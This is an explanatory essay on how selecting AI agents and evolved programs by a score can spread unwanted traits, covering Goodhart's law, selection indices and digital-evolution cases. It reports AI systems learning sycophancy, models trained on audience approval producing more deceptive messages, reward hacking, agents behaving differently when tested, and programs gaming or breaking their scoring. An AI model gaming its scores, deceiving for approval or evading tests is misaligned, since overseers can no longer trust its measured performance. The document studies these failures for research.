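An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer in the second market lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Agents whose prompts discouraged writing out their working lasted longer and left more descendants, but they also got more answers wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 under random replacement, so it did not depend on selection.

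In the token market, the wording that had spread to late prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In the market with fines, it included "Double-check your calculations" and instructions to work step by step.

In the control, where agents were replaced at random, accuracy rose to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the rewriting alone may also have favored longer working. The control is therefore a better baseline than the first round. Against that baseline, selection accounts for the higher accuracy in the market with fines and for both declines in the token market. It does not clearly account for the increase in tokens in the market with fines, since 443 tokens is not significantly more than the control's 383.

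In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. This never happened under random replacement, although both conditions replaced about two agents per round. When one founder's descendants take over, any other quirk of its prompt can spread too.

The researchers chose two traits that were already known to go together, so the experiment shows that a correlated response can be large but doesn't show how often one occurs. They tested one model on one kind of problem. They also didn't test a market that scored both accuracy and token use, which would be closer to an ordinary composite score. Such a score might have prevented the collapse, depending on the weights and on how much each trait varied.

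### Selection among a model's answers

Soubki and colleagues treat the answers that a single model could give as a population. They call a trait a hitchhiker if selection changes it even though the reward does not target it.

The first simulation was small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer's chance of a reward depended only on its hidden quality, but some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when it was more common among high-quality answers, and rarer when it was more common among low-quality ones. The Price equation reproduced these changes exactly, as it must. Estimates from samples of at least 64 answers per training step ended within about 0.005 of the true change.

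The simulation helps explain the sycophancy experiment, in which a small model learned to follow suggested answers if the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training. Each arithmetic question had four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time. A suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess, so following it correlates with reward. The model ended up ignoring suggestions that were right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, or 10% of the time, which is worse. A model that could already do the arithmetic would presumably gain less from following suggestions.

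To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model 512 questions twice each, suggesting a different wrong answer each time. They compared how often it chose a given wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested the other one, so a general preference for option B, for example, would not count as sycophancy.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained a larger model on school math problems and tracked its internal activity, which a tool called a sparse autoencoder had split into 32,768 features. They picked five features that were associated with correct answers before training, five associated with wrong answers and five unrelated to correctness. Over 20 training steps, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, mostly within the first five steps. The third group changed little.

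The part of the model that determined the features was frozen for this experiment, which made the transmission term zero. The Price estimate of each step's change correlated at 0.98 with a separate measurement, with a slope of 1.02, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

They then repeated the training without freezing anything, which let the transmission term differ from zero. On average, this term was 55% as large as the total change for features that had been associated with correct answers, but only 2% as large for those associated with wrong answers. One feature became less active even though selection favored it, because its transmission term of about −0.15 outweighed its selection term of about +0.10. Knowing that a trait is associated with reward is therefore not always enough to predict whether it will increase.

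### Weights that allow for correlation

Breeders have long had to improve several correlated traits at once. The standard method is the Smith–Hazel index, which Smith proposed for plants in 1936 and Hazel extended to livestock in 1943. It starts from how much each trait is worth and calculates the best weights for the measurements:

b = P⁻¹Ga

Here a is the list of values, such as the profit from one more liter of milk. G contains the heritable variances and covariances of the traits, P contains the variances and covariances of the measurements, and P⁻¹ is the inverse of P. The result, b, is the list of weights for the score. If children inherit everything that the measurements record, G equals P and b equals a, so the designer can weight each measurement by its value.

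Suppose that a noisy test measures contribution and a program measures polish exactly. Both traits have a heritable variance of 4, and their heritable covariance is −2. Noise adds 6 to the variance of the contribution test, making it 10. Contribution is worth 1 per unit and polish is worth nothing. The weights then have to satisfy

10b₁ − 2b₂ = 4

−2b₁ + 4b₂ = −2

The solution is b₁ = 1/3 and b₂ = −1/3. Polish does no harm, but the index subtracts it because polished agents tend to contribute less and the test of contribution is noisy. The next table compares this index with other scores, assuming the chosen parents score one standard deviation above average.

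| Score | Change in contribution | Change in polish |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution test + 2 × polish | 0 | +1.41 |
| Contribution test alone | +1.26 | −0.63 |
| Smith–Hazel index | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| Restricted index | +1.00 | 0 |

The last row shows a restricted index, for a designer who wants polish to stay the same. This kind of index, introduced by Kempthorne and Nordskog, uses the best weights that leave a chosen trait unchanged on average. In this example, it weights the contribution test twice as heavily as polish. Polish now has a positive weight, which offsets the decline that selection for contribution would otherwise cause. Keeping polish unchanged gives up 29% of the possible gain in contribution.

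*The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2022) explains that the standard theory of these indices assumes normally distributed values and requires the breeder to know P, G and a. The values in a are rarely known constants, since prices differ between places and change over time. Under the right conditions, the Smith–Hazel index improves total value more than selecting for one trait after another or rejecting animals that fall short on any single trait. Each added restriction makes the index a worse predictor of total value. A related index, which aims for a chosen amount of change in each trait, can move a trait in the wrong direction. *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint* adds that it isn't clear what restricted methods estimate.

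An index without restrictions can also change a trait that breeders want to keep stable. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* simulated 30 years of a grain-breeding program that aimed to raise yield, reduce chalky grains and keep plant height fairly stable. The Smith–Hazel index reduced chalkiness the most but also increased height the most, to a median of about 6.0. A simpler empirical index kept the median height at about 3.1.

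For AI agents, G will probably be the hardest part to estimate, because that requires measuring true contribution. It may be enough to measure contribution carefully in a sample of parents and children, then apply the resulting weights to easier measurements of everyone else. The weights would need regular updating. If the score subtracts polish, agents can game it by becoming less polished without contributing more.

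### Selection without a single score

Pareto selection uses no weights. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one. Pareto selection favors agents that no other agent dominates. Among the first four customer-service agents, B dominates C because it is equally accurate, faster and more highly rated. No agent dominates A, B or D. The composite score removed D, the slow agent that solves the most problems, but Pareto selection would keep it.

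This method requires the designer to know only which direction is better on each measurement, but it selects weakly when there are many measurements. Among twenty agents, about four on average are undominated with two unrelated measurements, and about fourteen with five. An agent that answers instantly but is always wrong also survives if no other agent is as fast.

*WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a system that evolves molecules for five objectives. The system fills half of each new population by a single score and half by Pareto ranking, which is meant to preserve diversity. It got the best overall scores of the seven methods compared. Its molecules were the least diverse on average, though their diversity varied widely between runs. The comparison does not show what the Pareto half contributed, because the system also differs from the others in many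 other ways.

Lexicase selection, developed for evolving programs, uses each test case's result separately. To choose a parent, it puts the cases in random order and keeps only the agents that did best on the first one. Among those, it keeps the best on the second case, and so on until one agent is left or the cases run out. It reshuffles the cases for each new parent. A specialist that solves one rare kind of problem can become a parent whenever that problem comes first, even if its average score is low.

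Lexicase selection needs a record of every agent's result on every case, and it gives no credit for being a close second. If we treat accuracy, speed and the judge's rating as three cases, A becomes a parent two-thirds of the time and D one-third. B never becomes one, although it is second or joint second on all three. Small random differences can also decide the outcome when results are continuous numbers such as response times, so some versions treat nearly equal results as ties. If one case rewards polish, a polished agent that contributes little can still win whenever that case comes first.

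## When does a higher score stop meaning a greater contribution?

An agent can score well because it contributes a lot, because it games the score, or because it was lucky in the test. Copying the highest scorers favors all three. The makeup of the next generation depends on how much the agents differ in contribution, gaming, and luck, and on whether the agents that game the score also tend to contribute less.

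### Contribution, gaming and luck

We can write an agent's score as

S = V + D + e

V is true contribution, in the same units as the score. D is score gaming that copies inherit, such as a habit of writing polished replies with little in them. The last part, e, is luck, which averages zero, is unrelated to V or D, and changes with every test.

Suppose that the system copies every agent above a cutoff and deletes the rest, which breeders call truncation selection. If V, D and e all follow normal distributions (bell curves), three steps give the change in average contribution:

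1. Among agents with a given score, average contribution rises in a straight line with that score. The slope is Cov(V, S) / Var(S).
2. The parents' average score is i × SD(S) above the population's. SD(S) is the standard deviation of the scores, and i, the intensity of selection, depends only on the share of agents that the system copies. For the top 10%, i is 1.755.
3. Multiply the two. Since Var(S) is the square of SD(S),

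change in mean V = i × Cov(V, S) / SD(S)

The same formula works for D and e. As an example, let V and D each have a variance of 1 and let e have a variance of 2, with all three independent. The variance of S is then 4 and its standard deviation is 2. If the system copies the top 10%, the advantages over the old average are:

| Part of the score | Covariance with S | Parents' advantage | Children's advantage |
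|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, V | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gaming, D | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Luck, e | 2 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Whole score, S | 4 | 3.51 | 1.76 |

(The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.) The parents score 3.51 points above average, but their exact copies score only 1.76 above it. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean. Retesting the parents would reveal it, because their average would fall by the same amount, but would not reveal the gaming, which would raise their scores just as it did the first time. Only a quarter of the parents' original advantage comes from contribution.

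### When contribution falls

Luck is unrelated to contribution, so

Cov(V, S) = Var(V) + Cov(V, D)

Contribution (V) therefore falls only if its covariance with gaming (D) is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of V. Equivalently, the correlation between V and D must be below −SD(V) / SD(D). Since no correlation can be below −1, this requires gaming to vary more than contribution. Luck makes the change in V smaller but cannot reverse it.

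If gaming has twice the standard deviation of contribution, the correlation between them has to be below −0.5 for copying the top scorers to lower average contribution. Suppose it is −0.8, and luck still has a variance of 2. Copying the top 10% then lowers average contribution by 0.54, while the children's average score rises by 1.62. The four agents scored by contribution plus twice polish also meet the condition, since twice polish has a variance of 14.75, contribution has a variance of 5, and their covariance is −5.5.

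Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a goal and an error that are normally distributed and may be correlated. As the cutoff rises, the average goal among those scoring above it changes in proportion to the cutoff, and the sign of the coefficient depends on the same sum of a variance and a covariance. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which rules out a negative coefficient.

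They also prove that the correlation between score and goal falls to zero among the very top scorers, even while the average goal keeps rising. In the example with independent parts, the correlation between S and V is 0.5 in the whole population but only about 0.23 among the top 10%. The score still helps to pick that group, but it is a poor guide to which members contribute most.

### The optimizer's curse

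A top score tends to be too high even if every score is right on average. If three equally good agents have scores with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three will average 0.85 above their true level. With thirty agents, the average is about 2 above. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions in general and recommends a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand.

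The correction gives a more realistic forecast, but it may not change which agents get copied. If all the agents took the same tests with the same amount of noise, the correction shrinks every score by the same fraction, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if some agents have taken fewer tests than others. In either case, the correction can't separate V from D without another measurement of V.

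On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, two of 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that selection inflated this figure by 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this inflation, because it comes from ranking noisy averages.

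The inflation can be much larger when a system selects repeatedly on a small test. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions in each round. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions, and Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 others. The final score on the fixed set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the 600 when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

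The gap lasts partly because the questions are reused. An instruction that happens to suit sixteen particular questions will suit them again in the next round, and so will an exact copy of it, so some of e in the notation above has turned into D.

Hu and Tang found similar gaps in GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. Starting from its own best result and using 16 questions for selection, GEPA raised its score by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

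### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

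The example with independent parts was a case of regressional Goodhart. Selecting for an imperfect score also selects for whatever else is in the score, so high scores overstate contribution. Every imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to deal with, because a Bayesian estimate can allow for it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values at which the usual relationship between score and contribution no longer holds. A 200-word reply may be more helpful than a 50-word one, but it doesn't follow that a 5,000-word reply would be very helpful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in training. High rewards reflect real quality at first, but they mostly reflect superficial features once the model's answers are unlike those the reward was based on.

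Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measurement without changing what it was supposed to indicate. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic judge may learn to reward length, even though making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the first two kinds need only selection, while the causal kind needs an intervention. In a population of agents, choosing parents is selection, and rewriting their prompts is an intervention. If the model that rewrites the prompts follows a judge's comments and adds length or polish, any resulting loss of contribution will therefore appear in the transmission term of the Price equation.

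Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone whose goals differ from the evaluator's exploits the measure. For example, an agent might work out how the test scores it and behave differently outside the test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this kind out because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. It was reasonable to assume this in 2022, but it is no longer safe to do so.

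### How selection changes the covariance

Selection can weaken the link between score and contribution even if no agent discovers anything new. In the example with independent parts, an agent with low V can reach the top 10% only with a lot of gaming or luck, so V and D have a covariance of −0.21 among the parents. The variance of V also falls, from 1 to 0.79. If the copies are exact, Cov(V, S) in the next generation is 0.58 instead of 1, and copying the top 10% again raises contribution by about 0.58, compared with 0.88 the first time. Animal breeders call this the Bulmer effect.

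New forms of gaming can make things worse, and evolved programs have often found exploits that their designers did not expect. Suppose one agent's prompt changes so that it skips a check. This adds 2 points of gaming and costs 0.5 points of contribution, so its score rises by 1.5. If a share p of the population has this exploit, and it is unrelated to other differences between agents, it adds

−0.5 × 1.5 × p(1 − p)

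to Cov(V, S). When 1% of agents have the exploit, this comes to less than −0.01 and hardly matters. When half of them have it, it is about −0.19. If other differences in contribution have a variance of 1, selection still raises average contribution. If that variance has dropped to 0.1 because most agents are already close to the best they can do, Cov(V, S) is about −0.09 and selection lowers contribution. (D is no longer normally distributed, but the sign is still right when copies are proportional to score.) Once every agent has the exploit, p(1 − p) is zero. The exploit then has no effect on selection, but every agent has lost half a point of contribution.

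When scoring errors are rare but large, copying only the very top scorers can raise contribution less than copying a larger group. Imagine 1,000 agents whose scores equal their contributions, except that a bug gives one random agent an extra 100 points. If contribution averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, copying the top 100 raises the average by about 1.7, because the other 99 agents have high contributions. Copying only the top agent doesn't raise it on average, because that agent is always the one with the bug. Without the bug, the top agent would have a contribution of about 3.2.

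*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that raising the score cutoff far enough can bring the average contribution of the selected agents back down to the population average. This happens when errors in the score are independent of contribution and heavy-tailed, and contribution has a much lighter tail. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal one. If independent errors have sufficiently light tails and contribution has no upper limit, average contribution keeps rising with the cutoff.

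*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for how selective a designer can safely be when the errors in the score have heavy enough tails. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Normally distributed errors allow much stronger selection.

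Light tails alone do not ensure that a higher score means a greater contribution. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, contribution is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Agents within 1 point of the average have random errors in their scores with a standard deviation of 2, and all other agents have accurate scores. Nobody's score is biased, but the very highest scores go almost entirely to agents near the average, because only their scores can be far too high. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which large errors are more likely when contribution is low. As the score cutoff rises, the average contribution of the selected agents falls toward the minimum.

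Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are trained to score answers, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimizing hard against a reward model lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happened because the errors were not independent of quality. A simple precaution for a composite score is to limit each measurement to a fixed range, so that one faulty measurement can add no more than its weight. This won't prevent smaller errors that tend to accompany low contribution.

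### Training models to win approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience's approval is the score. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same subject, and 20 simulated people with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the messages the majority preferred and, in one version, on the audience's comments too. For each task, GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new subjects for false or harmful content.

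These are the results with comments. The second column gives the trained model's share of wins against the untrained one. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

| Model and task | Wins | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
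| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Qwen's flagged social media posts rose sharply, from about 17 to 49. Llama's flagged sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and less false. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

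Like the simulated customers, real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Approval rose again, and so did misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. False claims therefore do not always help win approval, and whether they spread seems to depend on the model, the task and what the audience likes.

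*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden one that reflected safety. Training on the visible reward widened the gap between the two in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models were good enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering safer ones.

### Harder tests and fresh evaluators

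When a score stops tracking contribution, designers can change it by writing harder tests, using more questions or bringing in a new judge. Any of these might restore the covariance between score and contribution.

A harder test helps if nearly all agents get full marks on the old one but still differ in contribution, and helps less if they have become alike. A larger test reduces the effect of luck on scores, but its benefits also depend on whether there are good variants to find. In Hu and Tang's experiments on question classification, increasing the test from 16 to 256 items raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On school math problems, the larger test made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

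Larger tests also leave less of the budget for trying new variants. With the same budget, GEPA produced 91 programs when it used 16 questions and 9 when it used 256, and the larger test did not lead to better programs. Drawing new questions every round did not increase the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, though they ran that experiment only three times.

Training new evaluators as the model changes has worked better. In each of four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the researchers collected preferences between the current model's answers, trained a new reward model on them, and then trained the language model against it. The gap between the reward model's scores and true quality tended to shrink from round to round, especially when the researchers kept the preferences from all earlier rounds. Improvements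 slowed after the third round, and a small gap remained after the fourth. The models were small, and a larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of human raters and also defined true quality. The new preferences were therefore correct by definition, whereas a real judge's could be wrong.

If a new judge gives no credit for the exploit described above, agents with it score 0.5 points lower than those without it, and selection removes it. But this works only if some agents still lack the exploit or rewriting produces some without it. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues found that a model that had already exploited an early reward model often failed to recover when they continued training it. Restarting from the original model was more reliable.

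Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that designers need evidence of quality that is independent of the score they are optimizing. Hu and Tang tried a version of this by testing the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. The test took only a tenth as much evaluation as the loop did when the loop used 16 questions. On average, its estimates did not exaggerate the gains, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, as much as many of the gains. New questions of the same kind can expose luck and overfitting to the old ones, but not a trick that works on any question of that kind, such as formatting that always raises a judge's score, so a designer also needs to measure contribution in a different way.

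## What have evolved programs and digital organisms done with their scores?

Researchers were breeding computer programs long before large language models existed. Some copied the programs that did best on a score they had written, while others let programs copy themselves and watched which ones spread. Unwanted traits spread for four main reasons: the measure had a loophole, the trait was inherited along with a useful one, credit went to the wrong program, or selection favored self-copying over doing the task.

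### Loopholes in the measure

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs, circuits and robots. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise is a score that rewards something other than what its designer meant. For example, simulated creatures scored on their average speed over ten seconds evolved into tall towers that fell over.

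GenProg, which repairs faulty programs, gives a candidate repair more offspring the more tests it passes. In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the output was in order. A candidate that always returned an empty list passed, because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another project, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks, so selection could no longer favor the programs that worked.

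On the Avida platform, small programs called digital organisms copy themselves. Organisms that perform certain tasks run faster, and so reproduce faster. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, without improvements in reproduction confusing the results. He paused the system at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent.

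Rates of reproduction stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing whenever they received them. They survived the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped but did not solve the problem, because some organisms now performed the helpful tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test and could still benefit from them afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

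These organisms didn't have to understand that they were in a test, because Ofria's procedure deleted mutants that were fast in the test and kept those that were slow. Any mutant that was slow only in the test therefore had an advantage.

### Code that grows without being useful

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually represented as trees of instructions. It makes children by swapping branches between parents or by changing one parent at random. Over the generations, the programs tend to fill up with code that has no effect on what they do, a problem known as bloat. In the experiments of *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), each parent had won a contest among seven programs. Many runs ended because programs reached the size limit of a million nodes, or tree elements. Programs kept growing even after every program in the population first reached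 the same score.

The programs grew even though the score didn't reward size. Swapping randomly chosen branches leaves the average size unchanged, since one child gains what the other loses. The transmission term for size in the Price equation is therefore zero on average, so sustained growth requires a positive covariance between size and number of offspring.

Lehman and colleagues explain how this covariance can arise. Most random changes to working code do damage, but a change to useless code does nothing. Suppose that a program needs ten of its instructions, and that copying changes one instruction at random. If the program has 20 instructions, half of its children escape damage, and if it has 100, 90% of them do. The longer program scores no better than the shorter one, but more of its children keep their parent's score. In the next generation, long programs have a higher average score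 and so leave more offspring. (Biologists know a related effect as "survival of the flattest".)

*Emergent Phenomena in Genetic Programming* (Altenberg, 1994) classifies adaptive systems by which parts the designer specifies and which emerge. In genetic programming, the designer specifies the selection, but the genetics partly emerges. Useless code is part of the emergent genetics because the amount of it in a program affects how much harm the next change is likely to do.

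Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, give a different explanation. Usually, many more long programs than short ones behave in a given way. After the early generations, a search mostly finds programs that are as good as the existing ones but no better, and most of these are long. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* reviews this literature and adds a third possibility, that useless code gets copied along with the useful code next to it. This effect was first observed in simpler genetic algorithms.

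Experiments support the claim that selection causes the growth, whichever explanation is right. Langdon and Poli evolved programs to steer a simulated ant along a trail, with and without selection by score, and found that selection made the programs grow. *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* reached the same conclusion for programs that evolved by mutation, and supported it with Price's theorem. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Tackett (1994) found that average growth was proportional to the strength of selection, and that programs did not bloat when selection ignored the score.

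A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for size, so that the score becomes performance − c × size. If programs leave offspring in proportion to this score, selection leaves the average size unchanged when

c = Cov(performance, size) / Var(size)

If the covariance is 20 and the variance is 400, for instance, the penalty should be 0.05 points per instruction. This is a simple form of the restricted index that animal breeders use. In *Parsimony pressure made easy*, Poli and McPhee (2014) connect an equation for the change in program size to Price's theorem and use it to work out how to control growth. Like the weights of other indices, the penalty needs updating as the population changes.

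Selection can also preserve a valuable trait as a by-product. In Aevol, another platform for digital evolution, organisms can release a substance that helps their neighbors, but making it lowers their own fitness. When researchers increased this penalty, most populations quickly lost the genes for making the substance. Lehman and colleagues report that some populations consistently kept them, because those genes often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism. A mutation that stopped production would usually have damaged metabolism too.

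### Credit for the wrong program

A learning classifier system is a population of if–then rules that together choose what to do. A rule can be narrow ("if the light is red and the road is wet, brake") or general ("whatever happens, brake"). In the traditional design, each rule has a strength based on the payoff it has received. Strength affects both how often the system follows the rule and how often the system copies the rule.

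This can favor rules that are too general. For example, two situations might be equally common, with turning left earning 1,000 in the first and nothing in the second, where turning right earns 100. The rule "always turn left" earns 500 on average, while "turn right in the second situation" earns 100 every time it applies. Judged by payoff, the general rule is five times as strong, so the system may follow it even in the second situation and miss the 100 it could have earned there.

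In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system that bases reproduction on accuracy instead. Each rule predicts the payoff from using it, and rules with smaller errors leave more offspring. In the example, "always turn left" predicts about 500 and is wrong by 500 every time, while the narrow rule predicts 100 and is always right. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) calls the use of accuracy the most significant difference between XCS and earlier systems. Selecting for accuracy holds back inaccurate general rules, which would otherwise benefit from applying in more situations.

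A rule can also be accurate without being useful, such as one that correctly predicts a payoff of zero for a bad action. *Learning classifier systems with memory condition to solve non-Markov problems* (2012) explains that XCS keeps separate estimates for choosing actions and for choosing parents. XCS can therefore copy such a rule for its accuracy without taking the action the rule describes.

In the 1990s Eric Baum built Hayek, a system that used a market to try to solve the credit assignment problem. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a later version. Every agent has a rule, one possible action, some money and a bid. At each step the highest bidder buys "the world" from its previous owner and may then act on it. Agents with more than 1,000 units of money may have children. All agents pay a tax on their computing time, and earlier versions removed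 any agent that ran out of money.

Suppose that agent A buys the world for 30, does something useful and sells it to B for 50. B finishes the task and collects a reward of 100, so A has made 20 and B has made 50. A freeloader that bought the world from A for 50 and did nothing could expect to sell it for about 50, so it would make nothing and still have to pay tax. If the system instead shared the final reward equally among all agents that had taken a turn, the freeloader would get as much as A and B and could have as many children, so freeloading would become more common under this rule but not under the first.

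Even with ownership, agents can sometimes freeload. An agent that buys the world too cheaply can resell it at a profit without doing any work, at least until another agent bids more. The prices are also only as good as the agents' bids. Even so, recent work has returned to the idea. *Economy of Minds* (2026), on economic interactions among AI agents, cites three of Baum's papers.

### Selection for copying itself

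Tierra, a system created by the biologist Thomas Ray, has no score. Ray thought programs should be free to "invent their own fitness functions". *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how a run starts with one program of 80 instructions that only copies itself. Its descendants share a memory with room for 60,000 instructions and take turns using the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that have caused the most errors. Copying randomly changes about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and other bits change at a lower background rate.

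Programs in Tierra cannot overwrite one another, but they can run one another's code. In one case, a mutation in a single instruction made a program miscalculate its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying code, which came later in the program. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could use the copying code of a nearby 80-instruction program. In *parasites* (1996), Ray writes that such programs could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had about half as much to copy.

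The 45-instruction parasite depended on its host, the original program, and the two could coexist indefinitely, their numbers rising and falling in cycles. Resistant programs of 79 instructions evolved, followed by parasites that could get around the resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, eventually driving the parasites extinct. The hyper-parasites' descendants included programs that could reproduce only in groups, and then cheaters that exploited those groups.

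Ray's system had no score, but its rules for sharing processor time still determined which programs had an advantage. If every program gets the same amount of time per turn, selection favors short programs because they copy themselves faster. Making the time proportional to a program's length removes this advantage. A rule for sharing resources can therefore affect selection as much as an explicit score does.

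*Computational Life* showed that programs that copy themselves can emerge from random code without any score. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) built on that work by adding a task in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic or a cubic.

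In every round, each program tries its group's polynomial on three inputs. If it gets all three right, its chance of interacting with another program rises from 0.3 to as much as 1.0. The system then joins the two programs' code, runs it and splits the result back into two. The system doesn't copy programs automatically, so a program spreads only if its code overwrites its partner with a copy of itself. Correct answers give it more chances to do this.

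Selection initially worked against solving tasks. The first programs to copy themselves well used all 32 of their bytes for copying and had no room for calculation. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve polynomials, and the number of solved tasks, averaged over 100 runs, fell. Later, a different kind of program that needed only a few bytes to copy itself took over, and the average rose.

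The task also influenced how programs copied themselves. The compact method took over even when correct answers gave no advantage, because it withstood mutations better, but the takeover was slower. When the researchers removed the instruction that made this method easy, another compact method evolved. It reliably took over when correct answers gave an advantage, but without one it had not fully replaced the older method after ten million rounds.

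The study also includes a controlled counterpart to the Avida case. The longer a successful program had run during the test, the more the researchers reduced its chance of interacting. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped early in the test but not during reproduction. Their behavior depended on a part of the processor's memory that was almost always nonzero in the test and always zero otherwise. Across 800 runs, this behavior became more common as the penalty increased. Unlike the Avida organisms, these programs were doing what the penalty was meant to encourage, since they still gave correct answers and used less time. A program that behaves differently in a test is therefore not always gaming the score.

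Letting programs handle their own copying is a disadvantage for a designer who only wants solutions. When Cicala and colleagues made the system copy programs automatically, the programs solved more of the harder tasks. They no longer needed to spend any of their 32 bytes on copying, and their offspring inherited working code intact.

### How common are the failures?

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising cases and chose their favorites from 90 submissions, so their collection cannot show how often selection goes wrong. They suggest surveying researchers to find out. They also describe a bias in the other direction, because scientific papers usually present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. A published success may have followed several versions of the score that failed. The collection also includes valid solutions that selection found and nobody had expected.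 In the GenProg cases, correcting the score or banning certain behavior eventually produced working repairs.

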